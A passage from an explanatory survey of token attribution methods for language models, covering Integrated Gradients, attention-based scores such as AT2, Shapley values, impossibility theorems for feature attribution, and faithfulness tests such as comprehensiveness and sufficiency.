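where $g_i(z)$ is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the point $z$. For a token, $x_i$ stands for one entry of its embedding, and the token's score is the sum over its entries. In the repeated-name example with neither mention as the baseline, each one gets $\int_0^1 0.8(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.4$. This agrees with the Shapley value, but only because of the formula we chose for partial mentions. A real model could behave quite differently halfway between a padding token and "Sally", where there is no token at all.

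Researchers approximate the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps, each needing a forward and a backward pass. The scores should add up to the output minus the baseline output (the completeness axiom), so a large gap between the two suggests the calculation is inaccurate. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found a large gap in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The model kept changing which parts it used along the path from baseline to input. Holding that choice fixed reduced the gap substantially, but the scores then describe a model that can't reroute its tokens.

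A newer method, *DeltaTrace* (2026), masks tokens by replacing their embeddings with the end-of-text token's embedding. It runs the model on the original and masked prompts, then uses a backward pass to divide the difference in score among the tokens. The contributions sum to that difference, and some can be negative. The result depends on treating the end-of-text token as neutral, just as Integrated Gradients depends on its own baseline.

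### Building a score from attention weights

Attention weights are the cheapest material, because the model computes them anyway. The simplest score averages a token's weight over all heads and layers. Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing of tokens between layers. If $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for what each token keeps in its own residual stream, then rollout multiplies the layers together:

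$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right).$$

Rollout still ignores what the heads copy, so a head that attends to a sink counts as much as one that retrieves the answer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, which takes into account what they copy. It multiplies each token's attention strength by the vector copied from it and by the gradient of the output, and keeps only positive results.

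A more mathematically complex attribution score isn't necessarily a better one. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B by blanking out tokens in order of importance. On reading comprehension, averaged attention weights scored 72, compared with 62 for Integrated Gradients, 29 for gradient times input, 29 for rollout and 2 for a random ranking. The paper's own method, which needs one forward and one backward pass, scored 75. On factual sentences, rollout did worse than the random ranking.

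Averaging attention across heads works well for some models and badly for others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), it did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model read a report of a football game and answered that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals, while two others attended to unrelated parts of the report. The average weighted all these heads equally and gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

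### Learning which heads to trust

The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, called AT2 (Attribution with Attention), learns how much each head's attention reveals about the effect of removing a token. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s).$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives source $s$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the reply's tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the same for every prompt. A head with a coefficient of 2 and an attention weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the source's score, while a head with a coefficient of 0.1 and a weight of 0.8 adds only 0.08.

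To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 example prompts with replies. For each, they made 32 random ablations, in which every source had a 50% chance of being hidden from all heads, and recorded the probability of the original reply. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the visible sources and the log-odds of the reply. This regression is like the one for random deletions, except that it learns one set of coefficients for the model rather than a new set for each prompt.

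"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, on tasks such as summarising news and answering questions from documents. It also applied AT2 to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to find which parts of the model's written reasoning influenced its final answer. There were two tests of the scores. One removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the reply's log-probability fell. The other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of ablations, which remove random sets of sources. AT2 performed about as well as a separate regression fitted to many ablations of each prompt, and consistently better than average attention or gradients. It did about equally well whether it was trained on a general set of instructions or on examples from the task itself.

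The same coefficients may therefore work across tasks, but each model needs its own. The useful heads were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini and spread more evenly through the other two models.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs. After that, scoring a new reply takes less than half the time of a single forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. Fitting a separate regression for each reply takes at least 32 runs per reply for similar accuracy, so training AT2 saves computation after about 2,000 replies. It would be wasteful for a researcher with one puzzling prompt, but would soon be worthwhile for a company that wants to show sources for every answer.

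Besides testing how well the scores predicted the effects of ablations, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether they could improve a model's answers. They used HotpotQA, where each question requires combining information from two passages mixed in with several irrelevant ones. Models did much better when they saw only the two relevant passages. The researchers kept the passages that AT2 scored highest, discarded the rest and asked the question again. On 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or a 32-ablation regression did.

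This is good evidence that AT2 can find irrelevant passages, but HotpotQA includes distractors on purpose, so it is weaker evidence about prompts in which most of the text matters. The way AT2 is trained also limits its scores. It adds up separate effects, so it can't represent that either mention of Sally is enough. If the useful heads attended mainly to the later mention, the earlier one would probably get a low score even though it would also have been enough. And because correlation ignores scale, AT2 scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean a change of 0.4 in probability.

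The 2019 dispute did not settle how well attention weights predict effects in large models. AT2 shows that the weights can predict these effects once a researcher has measured which heads to rely on.

### Five choices behind every score

Sarpong and Commey attribute many disagreements between methods to five choices, which users often make without noticing. Not every method involves all five.

The value function settles what it means for a token to be absent. A researcher can delete the token, replace it with padding, or average over the words that might have stood in its place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do the last of these. Their score for token $i$ of a prompt $p$ with reply $r$ is

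$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_t B(t)\,P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ in place of } i)},$$

where $B(t)$ is the model's own probability for token $t$ at that position, given the rest of the prompt. They compute it with Bayes' rule, since the model itself predicts only from left to right.

Suppose a prompt gives the name only once, and the model gives that name a 95% probability based on the surrounding words. Deleting the name might lower the probability of the reply from 0.9 to 0.1, perhaps because the sentence is now broken. The log ratio is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which measures how much the model relies on the word being there. Averaging over replacements instead measures how much the word adds to what the model could predict from the surrounding words. If every other name also gives 0.1, the average is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and the score is ln(0.9/0.86), or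 about 0.05.

Shilpika and colleagues call their score parameter-free. The user doesn't have to choose a baseline or a number of samples, but averaging over likely words is still a choice about how to represent a missing token. It also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to evaluate every token in its vocabulary at every position. Even with GPT-2's fairly small vocabulary, a 30-token prompt has about 1.5 million variants.

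The reference is the text the researcher compares the prompt with. If an answer needs two facts, Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally between them when the reference contains neither, but gives all the credit to the second when the reference already contains the first. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's name affects a recommendation should compare it with other names rather than a blank, because real applications include a name.

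The path is the route the method takes from the reference to the actual prompt. For the repeated name, adding the first mention before the second gives them scores of 0.8 and 0, and the reverse order gives 0 and 0.8. Integrated Gradients adds both at the same rate, and Shapley values average over all orders. All of these methods divide the same total of 0.8, so completeness doesn't determine which division is right.

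The perturbation distribution has a similar effect in methods based on random deletions. Suppose each mention stays in the prompt with probability $q$, independently of the other. The regression coefficient for either mention is then $0.8(1-q)$, which is 0.4 when $q = 0.5$, 0.08 when $q = 0.9$, and 0.72 when $q = 0.1$. The usual setting of $q = 0.5$ is convenient, but the coefficients then describe the model's behavior on prompts with half their text missing, which may be far from the prompts a user cares about.

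The last choice, the conservation rule, applies to methods that start with the output and pass it backward through the model layer by layer. The best-known example is layer-wise relevance propagation. If an internal unit has a relevance of 0.9, and one input supplied 3 of its total activation of 5 and another supplied 2, the simplest rule passes back 0.54 to the first and 0.36 to the second. In the standard form of the method, the scores sum to the output itself rather than to its difference from a baseline. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a version for transformers.

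Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods disagree because they make different choices, we can't learn anything about the model from the disagreement. Averaging the results of several methods is therefore a poor solution. If leave-one-out gives a score of 0 and Shapley values give 0.4, the average of 0.2 isn't the answer to either method's question. Even when the question is clear, both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can provably fail at tasks people commonly use them for.

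### Which part of the reply to explain

A classifier produces one label, but a language model generates its reply one token at a time, using the tokens it has already generated as input. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only prompt tokens can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

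Both results are valid, but people easily confuse them. On 120 questions, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question. The question also shaped those earlier words, so the 25% doesn't capture all of its influence. Similarly, if a summary contains a false claim and most of the attribution goes to the words just before it, the source document may still have contributed. To find out, the researcher has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and divide the attribution among the words of the document alone.

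A researcher can also explain a whole phrase or reply. The usual target is the reply's log-probability, which is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Leave-one-out needs no extra runs for a longer reply, because each run gives the probabilities of all the reply's tokens. Other methods need more computation as the reply gets longer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that the computation its method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens explained.

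Summing over the reply tokens can also hide the effect that matters. If a prompt word raises the log-probability of one reply token by 1 and lowers that of another by 1, its score is 0. When a reply consists of a decision and a long polite explanation, most of the terms in the sum come from the explanation. It is usually better to score only the few tokens that state the decision, such as "Sally" or "reject", and keep the rest of the reply fixed. Averaging over all the steps, as the Metagame paper does, suits questions about the general style or content of a reply.

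### How large a unit to score

A token is often the wrong unit to score, even though scores for single tokens look precise. In experiments by Shilpika and colleagues, the label "Question", a single token, scored high, while "Passage", which the models split into two tokens, scored lower. Some of this difference may come from the tokenizer rather than the words' importance.

Longer units reduce such problems and take less computation, since a page may have 500 tokens but only 25 sentences. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for long conversations, scores each token, then combines the scores by sentence to reduce noise from punctuation and common words. Each turn of the conversation gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence, so a long turn doesn't rank highest merely because it has more sentences. However, a turn that contributes a little in many places gets a low score.

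The score for a larger unit can differ from the sum of its parts' scores. The leave-one-out scores for the two mentions of Sally sum to 0, but removing both together gives a score of 0.8. The unit should therefore match what someone might remove or change, such as a paragraph for an editor or every mention of a person for a privacy officer.

### Replies that vary

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If a researcher deletes a word and gets a different reply, the deletion may not have caused the change.

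One solution is to fix a reply and measure how its probability changes, without generating a new one. Shilpika and colleagues prompted each model 500 times and explained the most frequent reply. A negative score means that the reply would have been more probable with other words in the prompt. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, gave a muddled answer to a question about the launch of the Cassini space probe. The second half of the label "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave a higher probability to an ending that would turn the label into something like "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered clearly that the year was 1997. This shows that a score can help researchers choose what to test, but one success doesn't make changing words with negative scores a reliable way to repair prompts.

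Explaining one reply is not enough if the model might have given many others. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare sets of replies. They replace a token with one of similar meaning, collect several replies to each version of the prompt, and measure how similar the replies are in meaning. The token mattered if replies to different versions differ more than replies to the same version. In one of their examples, a model's legal advice depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

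Replacing tokens and comparing the replies requires no access to the model's probabilities or internals, so it works on a commercial chatbot. But testing five replacements for each token in a 100-token prompt, with 20 replies per version, would take about 10,000 replies. Replacing "Sally" with "Sarah" also shows only whether the model is sensitive to a similar name, while deleting "Sally" tests whether the reply depends on having a name there at all.

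| Question | Score | Cost for $n$ tokens or passages | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I delete this one piece? | Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ runs | Probability of a given reply |
| How should I divide credit among sources that may repeat each other? | Shapley values | $2^n$ runs, or about $n$ per sampled order | Probability of a given reply |
| How does this prompt differ in effect from a chosen reference? | Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Internals |
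| Which tokens might deserve a closer look? | Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | Internals |
| Which passages mattered, for thousands of replies from one model? | AT2 | About 64,000 runs once, then less than one per reply | Internals |
| How much does this word add to what the rest of the prompt implies? | Probabilistic attribution | One evaluation per vocabulary token at each position | Probabilities of all tokens |
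| Would a similar word change the replies? | Comparison of sampled replies | Often thousands of replies | Replies only |

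## What attribution scores cannot prove

If an auditor runs Integrated Gradients on a model that screens job applications and the applicant's name scores almost 0, the name may still have affected the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem about a group of scores that includes Integrated Gradients and the usual kind of Shapley values. Someone who knows only these scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at telling whether changing an input changes the output.

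("Feature" in the title again means a part of the input, here simply called an input.)

### The test and its guarantee

The theorem is about a model $f$ that takes $p$ numbers and returns one. The user wants to explain the model's output at a point $x$ compared with a baseline distribution $\mu$, which is a range of reference points instead of a single one. The theorem covers every score that has two properties.

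The first is the completeness axiom, with the average output over the baseline in place of a single baseline output:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

The second property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, then input $j$ must get the same score it would get from $f_j$ alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, the most common way to compute Shapley values for a model's inputs. SHAP fills in absent inputs with values drawn from the baseline.

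The user wants to know what happens to the output when input $j$ moves by up to a small distance $\delta$ from its actual value. Bilodeau and colleagues consider two versions of this question. Someone who suspects that an image classifier relies on a watermark asks whether the output changes at all. A rejected borrower asks whether a higher income would raise or lower the output.

They treat each version as a hypothesis test. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the model is constant in input $j$ near $x$, and the alternative is that it varies substantially. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, such as "reject if the score is above 0.1 or below −0.1". Two numbers measure its quality:

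- Specificity is the probability that the test correctly keeps the null hypothesis, for the model on which it does this worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the test correctly rejects the null hypothesis, again for the model on which it does this worst.

A perfect test scores 1 on both. A biased coin that rejects 30% of the time, whatever the model, has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem says that for every complete and linear score, and every test that uses only that score,

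$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

So no such test is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip. A rule with a fixed threshold always answers yes or no, so at least one of its two numbers must be 0.

The theorem applies only when the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about and the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with 0, meet the second condition.

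### How two different models get the same score

For a model that is a sum of one-input functions, the two properties fix the score completely. By linearity, only $f_j$ matters for input $j$, and by completeness its score must be

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

This score compares the output at $x_j$ with an average over the whole baseline, but the user is asking about a small neighbourhood of $x_j$. Changing the model far from $x_j$ can change the average, and therefore the score, without affecting the model's output in that neighbourhood.

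Suppose a model has one input, set to $x = 1$, with a baseline spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the user wants to know what the model does between 0.9 and 1.1. Model A returns 0 everywhere, so its score is 0. Model B returns $x - 1$ between 0.9 and 1.1, −0.1 below that range and 0.1 above it. Its score is also 0, because it returns 0 at $x = 1$ and averages 0 over the baseline, but its output rises throughout the range the user is interested in.

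We can also give either model any other score. For example, suppose we add a triangular bump of height 4 to model A between 1.4 and 1.8. Its area is 0.8, so it raises the average over the baseline by 0.4 and lowers the score from 0 to −0.4. The model is still flat around 1. A taller bump would lower the score further, and an upside-down one would raise it. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build such a bump.

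To prove the theorem, we start with any model for which the null hypothesis is true and call its scores $s$. We then build a second model for which the hypothesis is false, adding a bump that gives this model the same scores. The test depends only on $s$, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $h$ for both models. It is right about the first with probability $1 - h$ and about the second with probability $h$. Specificity is therefore at most $1 - h$ and sensitivity at most $h$, so their sum is at most 1.

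### The wrong sign from a simple curve

Nobody would deliberately train a model with such a bump, so the proof may look contrived. But very simple functions can also get misleading scores. An example adapted from Bilodeau and colleagues uses the curve

$$f(x) = ax^2 - x$$

at $x = 1$, with a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6. (Values spread evenly between about −1.34 and 1.34 would do.) The output at 1 is $a - 1$ and the average baseline output is $0.6a$, so the score is $0.4a - 1$. The slope of the curve at 1 is $2a - 1$.

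| $a$ | Score | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.6 | +1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +5 |

The score and the slope have opposite signs whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5. If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30% of the time. At $a = 2.5$, the score is 0 even though the output is rising steeply.

The score of −0.6 at $a = 1$ correctly indicates that the output there is 0.6 lower than the average over the baseline. But moving from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11, so a borrower would be wrong to read the negative sign as meaning that a higher $x$ lowers the output. Using another complete method wouldn't help, because with only one input, the completeness axiom alone determines the score. Integrated Gradients and SHAP therefore have to agree on it.

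### Trained networks

A theorem about the worst possible model doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, ten times on each. They computed attribution scores for 20 test examples and compared them with what the networks did when an input changed. In one test they checked whether the output rose or fell, and in the other whether it was flat or varied.

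For each method, the researchers plotted the share of true positives against the share of true negatives as the threshold varied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to the line for random guessing. The researchers also reported accuracy, which is easier to misread. If the output rises in 80% of cases, always answering "it rises" is right 80% of the time without using the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than this kind of guessing.

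A method can fail even if the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) or LIME, because they don't satisfy the completeness axiom. They did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but all three stayed near chance on the images.

The plain gradient's success on some tables is unsurprising, because Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that it works for questions about a small enough neighbourhood of $x$, where the slope at $x$ determines the answer. In the example above, the gradient at $a = 1$ is +1, which is correct. The gradient becomes less reliable as the neighbourhood grows, because the slope can change within it.

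These experiments used much smaller models than today's language models, and the questions were about numbers and pixels instead of words. They show that the failure also occurs in models that weren't built to cause it, but they don't give an error rate for tokens.

### How far the theorem reaches

The guarantee is missing because the user doesn't know which model in a large class they have. On a particular model, the scores could be quite informative. Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B ranked tokens better than random orderings did for 91% of the explained tokens when the test removed the top-ranked tokens first, and for 78% when it restored them first. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the result concerns one model and a different question. But Nguyen had to run the model on altered prompts to establish it, because users can't tell from the scores alone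 how reliable they are.

The theorem doesn't cover the many methods that fail the completeness axiom. Leave-one-out failed it on the prompt that named Sally twice, though it still measures the effect of removing one mention. The theorem also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, which replaces absent inputs with values that fit the remaining ones.

Nguyen points out that the theorem also doesn't apply to the Integrated Gradients scores on OLMoE, because they missed the total that completeness requires by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. This doesn't make the scores more trustworthy, since the inaccurate calculation lost one of the properties that made the method attractive without gaining another.

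The theorem's inputs are continuous numbers, so its implications for text are less obvious. Bilodeau and colleagues say that similar results hold for discrete inputs with more than a few distinct values. A position in a prompt can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, so such a result probably applies to the question "would some other name here change the answer?" Shapley values for tokens usually work with only two states, present and absent. The argument with the bump fails in that case because there is no other value at which to place the bump.

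The same kind of failure can still occur with two states. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "It is not true that Sally is not at home", followed by a question about whether she is at home. Suppose also that the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for the full sentence, 0.1 if either "not" is missing, and 0.9 if both are. Starting from the sentence with neither "not", adding either one lowers the probability by 0.8, and then adding the other raises it by 0.8. Each "not" therefore has a Shapley value of (−0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0, although deleting either one from the full sentence would reverse the answer.

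*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes a similar problem for classifiers whose inputs are all yes or no. In functions with at most four inputs, an input that is formally relevant to the prediction can have a Shapley value of 0, while an irrelevant input can have a nonzero value, sometimes the largest of all.

### When zeros do prove something

A score of 0 at one point proves little, so researchers often average the absolute SHAP values over a whole dataset and discard the inputs with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail too. In their counterexample, all the data points lie on a ring when plotted by two inputs. The model's output depends on the first input, yet that input's SHAP value is 0 at every point on the ring. This happens because SHAP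 combines input values from different data points, so it also evaluates the model off the ring, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the outputs to make the terms in the first input's SHAP value cancel.

They also prove that if an input's SHAP value is 0 for every combination of the values each input can take, including combinations that never occur in the data, the model doesn't depend on that input for any of those combinations. A model with a single input shows why. The SHAP value is the output minus the average output, so a value of 0 at one point means only that the output equals its average there. If the SHAP value is 0 at every point, the output always equals its average, so it is constant.

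To apply this to a table of data, a researcher shuffles each column separately before computing the SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average SHAP value then justifies dropping the input, even if the researcher approximates the values with KernelSHAP, as is usual. Shuffling is less useful for prompts, because filling each position with an independently drawn token produces mostly nonsense, and a token might affect the output on nonsense for reasons that don't apply to real prompts.

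### What later papers got wrong

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is much narrower than some later papers suggest. It covers only some attribution methods, and it isn't about disagreement between them. Integrated Gradients and SHAP could agree perfectly and still both have the wrong sign, as they do for the curve above. Sarpong and Commey, however, describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable.

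SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about what follows from having both properties. A 2026 paper on another impossibility result wrongly says they proved that the two properties can't coexist. A reader who relied on such a description might give up on attribution altogether, or trust a method because it lacks one of the properties. Bilodeau and colleagues support neither response. They recommend choosing a concrete question and then querying the model directly.

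### When equally good models disagree

The paper that makes the second mistake has a sound theorem of its own, about a separate problem. Two inputs can be so closely related that a model could rely on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that no single ranking of such inputs can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: whenever a model's own scores put one input above another, the ranking does too.
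- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: the ranking puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

The theorem assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, the first has the higher attribution score in some model in the class and the second has the higher score in another. The paper calls this the Rashomon property.

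In a dataset on breast tumours, for example, perimeter and area have a correlation of 0.98. Suppose perimeter has the higher score in one model and area has the higher score in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say perimeter. If the ranking is stable, it also puts perimeter first for the second model. But to be faithful to that model, it has to put area first, so a complete ranking can't be both stable and faithful here.

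Caraker and colleagues wrote this proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The project contains 305 checked theorems and lemmas, some of which, such as formulas for how lopsided the scores become, rest on further assumptions about particular kinds of model. Since the main argument is so short, the more important question is when the Rashomon property holds.

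If two inputs, such as a tumour's perimeter and area, are interchangeable in the data and the model class doesn't favour either, then swapping their roles in a model that relies more on perimeter gives an equally accurate model that relies more on area. Real inputs are seldom exactly interchangeable, so Caraker and colleagues also measured how often rankings change. They trained 50 models on the tumour data using XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The order of two closely related measurements, the "worst" perimeter and the "worst" area, flipped in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order flipped in only 2% of comparisons.

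Some of this variation came from the test data, which differed from model to model. When the researchers kept the test data fixed, the share of pairs that flipped more than 10% of the time fell from 37% to 23%. Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unreliable. On a set of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one input in each pair was clearly more important.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores across many models and accepting ties between inputs that can't be separated. This improves stability but gives up completeness. In their synthetic data, averages over 25 models flipped less than 1% of the time. In the tumour data, the worst pair still flipped 30% of the time with 25 models, so that many won't always be enough.

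### One fixed language model

The 2026 theorem does not rule out ranking tokens for one fixed language model. If a researcher asks which tokens mattered to Llama 3.1-8B on a given prompt, there is only one set of weights. The ranking doesn't have to suit any other model, so it can follow Llama's scores exactly and order every pair of tokens. Caraker and colleagues make the same point about published rankings of the tumour measurements. A ranking from one model is not wrong about that model, but another researcher who repeats the training may not get the same ranking.

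A ranking is "faithful" here only in the sense that it agrees with the model's attribution scores, whether or not those scores reflect what the model does. If the scores are misleading, a faithful ranking will be misleading in the same way. The earlier theorem concerns this gap between the scores and the model's behaviour, which exists even when there is only one model.

A claim that extends beyond one set of weights has to be tested on retrained models. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 25 models evaluated the same 10,000 loan applications, which included five correlated kinds of income. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the most important reason for the rejection depended on which model was used. A lender using one of these models could correctly report that model's top reason to an applicant, but couldn't claim that the data made this reason more important than the others,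 or that it would still be the top reason after the next update.

Language models may have the same problem, but the evidence is thin. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, five times to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They ranked tokens by the attention they received, averaged over all heads and layers, and found that 14.5% of neighbouring pairs, including "not" and "bad", changed order more than 10% of the time. With only five models, a different order in one of them is enough to put a pair over 10%. When the researchers instead added random noise to the attention weights, the figure rose to 88%, but that noise was much larger than the changes fine-tuning makes.

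Averaged attention is also a poor stand-in for an attribution score, and tokens in a sentence don't form correlated groups the way columns in a table do. Caraker and colleagues therefore call these results suggestive and don't claim to have extended the theorem to transformers. To claim that language models in general rely on "not" more than on "bad", a researcher would have to compare several separately trained models, because one model's scores can't show how much scores vary between models.

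## Testing a score against the model's behaviour

Papers that propose a new attribution score now routinely test it by changing the prompt and measuring the output, as Nguyen did for Integrated Gradients. The results are easy to misread because the altered prompts are often unlike any text the model normally receives.

### Removing the top tokens, or keeping only those

*ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, made two tests standard. Let $T$ be the tokens with the highest scores and $f$ the probability of the model's original answer. Then

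$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T \text{ alone}).$$

A good score should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the tokens that matter should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone should nearly preserve that confidence. Conventions vary, so it helps to check each paper's formulas. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, while *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives the usual formulas but swaps their verbal descriptions.

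Suppose the prompt that names Aunt Sally twice also mentions bread. The model answers "Sally" with probability 0.9 if it sees at least one mention of her, and 0.1 otherwise. If the prompt is cut to two words, the probability is 0.6 as long as one of them is "Sally". Two attribution methods agree on the most important token but not on the second.

| Method | Top two tokens | Without them | Comprehensiveness | With only them | Sufficiency |
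|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both mentions of Sally | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | First mention, "bread" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Comprehensiveness exposes method B's mistake, but sufficiency doesn't. If the test had removed only the top token, comprehensiveness would have been 0 for both methods, so researchers usually try several cut-offs, or remove tokens one after another and average the results.

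Both tests use only the order of the tokens. Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey describe, also uses the size of the scores. It adds up the scores of the removed tokens, compares this sum with the actual change in the output, and averages the squared error over many removals. Suppose the test removes the first mention, the second, or both, equally often. Removing one mention doesn't change the output, but removing both changes it by 0.8. Shapley values of 0.4 for each mention are correct for the pair but off by 0.4 for each single removal, so their infidelity is 0.107. Leave-one-out scores of 0 are correct for single removals but off by 0.8 for the pair, so their infidelity is 0.213. If the test made only single removals, leave-one-out would do better, with an infidelity of 0.

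A score of 0.27 for each mention does better than either on the mixed test, with an infidelity of 0.071, because a regression on those three removals gives 0.27. So infidelity favours scores fitted to the removals used in the test. That is fine if the user cares about those changes, but otherwise a low infidelity shows little more than that the regression worked.

### Text with holes

Deleting "Sally" from "My aunt is called Sally" removes a name but also leaves a broken sentence, and the model's output may change for either reason. Training data contains few such fragments, so a model's behaviour on them may have little to do with how it handles whole text. A method that ranks grammatical words highly could do well on comprehensiveness only because removing those words damages the sentence most.

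Papers replace removed tokens in different ways. Jantsch and colleagues set their embeddings to zero. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark where a text stops. Its method won all 40 comparisons in its main test on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, but they all used this same unusual replacement.

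A random ranking helps show how much of the fall comes from damage to the input alone. On the scale of Jantsch and colleagues, where a lower number means that blanking out tokens hurt more, a random order scored 84 on film reviews, 51 on reading comprehension and 14 on short factual sentences. The best method scored 5 on the factual sentences, so most of the fall there happened whichever tokens were blanked out first. Some of that fall reflects the tokens' importance, since nearly every word of a short sentence may matter, but the test can't separate this from the damage. Any result for an attribution score therefore needs the result for a random ranking as a comparison.

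Hsia and colleagues showed that a program can match a model on whole texts but respond very differently when tokens are removed. They trained classifiers on film reviews and treated the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. They then trained a second classifier to recognise whether a text was a whole review, only the explanation tokens, or only the remaining tokens. Their program used this second classifier to decide how to respond. It passed whole reviews to the original model, but when it received only the remaining tokens, it reported a confidence of 0 in the original answer.

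The trick left the predictions on real reviews and the highlighted words unchanged, but it raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 for LIME, the best method without the trick.

Nobody is likely to build a commercial model this way, but the experiment shows that comprehensiveness depends on how a model responds to texts it never receives in use. Similarly, the bump in the proof of the impossibility theorem changed a score without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

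Some proposed repairs bring new problems. One is to remove the top tokens from the training texts too and retrain, so that texts with missing tokens are no longer unusual for the model. But as Hsia and colleagues point out, the retrained model is not the one we wanted to explain. Another repair, EVAL-X, trains a separate model on randomly masked text and uses it to predict the label from the highlighted tokens. A method can exploit this test by encoding the label in its choice of tokens, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found that two simple codes of this kind got the best possible marks.

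### Methods that keep different amounts of text

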